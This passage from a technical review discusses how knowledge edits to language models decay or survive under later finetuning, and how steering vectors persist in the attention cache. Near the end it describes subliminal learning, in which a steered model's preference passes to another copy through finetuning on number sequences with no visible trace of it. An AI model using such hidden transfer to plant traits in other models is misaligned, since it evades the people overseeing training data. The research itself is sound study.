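Cheng and colleagues conclude that AlphaEdit's edits decay more than MEMIT's. The clearest case is Llama 2 with 100 edits, where both editors started well and LoRA lowered MEMIT's success from 86.0% to 76.3% and AlphaEdit's from 93.3% to 58.0%. The pattern is less consistent elsewhere. On GPT-2 XL with 1,000 edits, for example, LoRA removed 44% of MEMIT's success and 41% of AlphaEdit's.

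Their explanation is that AlphaEdit stores edits in directions that existing knowledge hardly uses. They argue that training can write in those directions without affecting the finetuning loss. The overlap formula suggests the opposite, because a gradient step writes along the key of the finetuning example. If no example uses a direction, the gradient there is zero and the step doesn't change what is stored there.

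LoRA is a partial exception because it can write in directions that the finetuning data never use. It adds a product BA to the matrix, where A starts random and B starts at zero. The first step on B changes the readout for k by η(qᵀAᵀAk)e, which can be nonzero even when q and k are perpendicular. This change depends on k but not on how the editor stored v, so it should affect MEMIT and AlphaEdit about equally when they use the same keys.

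If later finetuning changes the key, it could affect a plain overwrite and a strict null-space write differently. Suppose ordinary keys use mainly the first coordinate, and an edit must add 1 to the readout for k = (3, 1). The overwrite adds (0.3, 0.1) to the weights, while the null-space write adds (0, 1). If finetuning earlier layers moves the key to (3, 0.5), the overwrite still contributes 0.95, but the null-space write contributes only 0.5. A shift in the first coordinate would affect only the overwrite. A random shift disturbs the null-space write more, because that write is about three times as long. MEMIT discourages changes in heavily used directions without forbidding them, so it should fall between the two. Comparing edited keys before and after finetuning would test this explanation.

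There is evidence that an edit's success also depends on layers outside the edit. When Cheng and colleagues froze the edited layers of Llama 2 and finetuned the rest, the success rate of 1,000 AlphaEdit edits from CounterFact fell from 100% to 60.3%. Finetuning only the edited layers lowered it to 57.8%.

They also report that finetuning all layers did less harm than either, leaving 90.55%. But their main results for the same model, editor and dataset range from 48.6% to 56.9%, and they list the same 90.55% for GPT-2 XL with DoRA. The surprising order may therefore come from a mix-up between models.

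### When unrelated finetuning helps

After 1,000 MEMIT edits on GPT-2 XL, finetuning all weights raised edit success by 3.37 points. After either 100 or 10,000 edits, it raised success by about one point. Cheng and colleagues suggest that edits in a batch can conflict. One edit may make "English" more likely as one person's native language, while another suppresses "English" in favour of "Russian". If finetuning erases the second edit, the first may start to work.

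The overlap formula allows this, because the change η(qᵀk)e can move a readout towards its target as well as away from it, but it doesn't explain why unrelated examples would help on average. The commonsense questions may also have taught GPT-2 XL to answer more directly, which raises zsRE scores. On CounterFact, which only compares the probabilities of two given answers, MEMIT's success fell from 93.4% to 92.6%. But learning to answer questions can't be the whole explanation, because LoRA training on the same questions cut zsRE success to 43.5%.

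AlphaEdit's results make this harder to interpret. After full finetuning, GPT-2 XL scored only 19% to 22% on AlphaEdit's CounterFact edits, about the same as the unedited model in Meng and colleagues' tests. If overlap is the main cause, two editors that use similar keys shouldn't have such different scores. Either AlphaEdit's edits are extremely sensitive to changes in other layers, or something went wrong in one set of runs. A three-point gain also needs to be tested over repeated finetuning runs before it can count as evidence for any mechanism.

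### Edited facts compared with pretrained ones

Finetuning can also erase what a model learned in pretraining, so the loss of edits should be compared with that loss. Wen and Zhang (2025), in *On the Retention of Edited Knowledge in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, compared 50 edited facts with 100 facts that the model already knew. They removed finetuning texts that shared important words with the facts. The table gives the results for Llama 3 8B after finetuning on instructions and answers.

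| Editor | Edited facts retained | Pretrained facts retained |
|---|---|---|
| ROME | 37.4% | 82.4% |
| finetuning one layer | 63.4% | 83.1% |
| MALMEN | 81.5% | 81.7% |

MALMEN uses an auxiliary network to propose weight changes and combines them by least squares. It edited the last six layers, while ROME edited layer 6, so the difference between them may come partly from the choice of layers.

Finetuning weakened ROME's edits even though the model started out highly confident in them. On GPT-2 XL, the edited answer typically had a probability above 99%, while pretrained answers had about 60%. One edit named Apple as the developer of Windows Mobile 6.5. During finetuning on web text, the probability of "Apple" fell from 99.2% to 29.7% after 0.4 passes through the data and to 4.9% after 1.2 passes. "Intel" replaced it, and the original answer, "Microsoft", did not return to the top three.

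Cheng and colleagues also found that models often switched to a related word after losing an edit. This is consistent with an overwrite, in which the edit removes the old value from the readout. Later training then adds new content but does not specifically restore the old answer.

Wen and Zhang suggest that pretrained facts last longer because the model learned them from many phrasings and stored them across several layers. Overlap at one matrix can't explain the difference by itself, since a gradient step disturbs equally overlapping keys by the same amount. But damage to one layer matters less if several layers contribute to an answer.

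Their tests of different layers on GPT-2 XL fit the formula better. When they finetuned only layers after the 40th, which could change neither the edited matrix nor its keys, ROME's early edits survived as well as pretrained facts. When they finetuned five layers at a time, edits survived worst if those layers were centred on the edited layer.

ROME's edits survived best when the finetuning data were other CounterFact statements in the same format. This goes against a simple overlap account, in which similar prompts might be expected to produce similar keys and so do more damage. Wen and Zhang think matching formats help preserve the edit, but the CounterFact run also used less data and a lower learning rate than the one on web text.

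### Finetuning around an edit

A developer who knows the edited keys could protect them during finetuning with a null-space constraint, as AlphaEdit does for ordinary keys. This would work as long as the edited keys didn't change. Cheng and colleagues propose a similar projection but don't test it.

*OPLoRA* (2025) protects pretrained knowledge by keeping LoRA updates orthogonal to the strongest singular directions of the weights, and reports much less forgetting. This might not protect edits made with AlphaEdit, which places them in directions that ordinary inputs rarely use. Restricting finetuning to weaker directions could even bring its updates closer to those edits.

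Later training that includes the edited fact can also strengthen the edit, because the prediction error at k then moves the readout back towards v. *EtCon* (2025) does this by following the edit with reinforcement learning that rewards the model for using the new fact in its own answers.

### What steering leaves in the cache

A steering vector isn't stored in the model's weights, so finetuning can't overwrite it. Finetuning can change how later layers respond to the vector, but often not by much. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) trained vectors that improve mathematical reasoning and moved them between base, instruction-tuned and mathematics-tuned versions of the same model, where they still helped in most cases.

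Within a conversation, the cache can carry a steering vector's effect to later tokens even after steering stops. In *One Token Can Be Enough*, steering only the last token of a prompt made OLMo 3 7B begin its reply with "Sorry" and go on to refuse. This example doesn't show how much of the effect on later tokens came from the cache and how much came from the model having already written "Sorry".

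*VERS* (2026) measures the cache's effect separately. It steers reasoning models to express less doubt by adding a vector only at paragraph breaks, which make up 3% to 5% of tokens. *VERS* ran the model over the text of 789 steered answers with and without the vector, and the altered cache changed the predictions for later tokens very little. Steering still remained effective through long answers. Among the sixth to tenth paragraphs, 41.8% began with doubt without steering and 0.4% with it. The vector was added again at each break, so this persistence doesn't require the cache to carry the effect forward.

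A larger edit made directly to the cache can have a lasting effect. In *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs*, Belitsky, Kopiczko and colleagues (2025) add mean-difference vectors to the cached keys and values of one prompt token, in every layer, and then let the model write freely. This made Llama 3.1 8B reason in steps, which nearly doubled the average length of its answers, from 156 to 297 tokens. Accuracy rose from 66.2% to 73.6% for Llama 3.1 70B on a set of mathematics problems, but fell from 76.3% to 75.8% for the 8B model on GSM8K.

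In linear attention, adding cs to the cached value stored under key k is an additive write, because it adds cskᵀ to the memory matrix. In softmax attention, each later token receives cs multiplied by its attention weight on the edited token, so the edit lasts as long as later tokens attend to that entry.

Replacing a fact in the cache is harder because the entries for later tokens already contain information derived from the old fact. *Models Take Notes at Prefill* (2026) found that updating only the entries for the fact itself had almost no effect on the model's decision, while also recomputing the entries for all later tokens changed the decision fully.

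### Text that carries steering on, or corrects it

A model can also recover while steering continues. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) steered models towards topics unrelated to the question. In one example, Llama 3.3 70B was asked about probability, began to discuss standing and sitting, wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and returned to the question. It restarted and improved in 3.8% of answers, compared with under 1% for four smaller models. These figures leave out recoveries without an explicit restart.

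To find out what triggers a restart, researchers gave the off-topic beginnings to the same model without steering. It tried to correct itself in 7% to 13.5% of cases and succeeded in about 95% of those attempts. With steering on, it tried in 2% to 3% of comparable cases and succeeded about half the time. Reading the off-topic text is therefore enough to trigger a correction, and continued steering interferes with correction.

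McKenzie and colleagues tested whether on-topic text explains why the model stays on topic afterwards. Under continued steering, relevance averaged 8.7 with no earlier text, 30.4 after an ordinary on-topic passage of matching length, and 54.5 in the model's own text after a correction. They infer that recent on-topic text explains only about half of the recovery. However, they selected corrected answers that had improved, while the other two conditions were new attempts, and this could account for some of the remaining difference.

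Finetuning on text from a steered model can carry the effect of steering into the weights of another copy. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) steered a model towards a preference, such as liking cats, while it wrote number sequences. They removed visible references to the preference and finetuned an unsteered copy on the numbers. The copy acquired the preference, and its activations shifted in a direction close to that of the original steering vector. They also trained copies on numbers from a model that had the preference in its prompt. Resetting these copies' activations along the learned direction removed over half of the effect.

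The overlap formula suggests how such unrelated text could have this effect. Over many examples, the readout for k changes by η times the sum of eᵢ(qᵢᵀk). If the errors eᵢ share a small component along the steering vector, and the keys also share a component, the changes add up even for prompts about other subjects. Blank and colleagues found a small, consistent component of the gradient along the vector. Plain gradient descent failed to transfer the preference because a few very large gradients outweighed this component, whereas Adam, an optimiser that rescales each parameter's updates, succeeded. The preference transferred only with low-rank training, and the vectors generally did not carry over to a different model.
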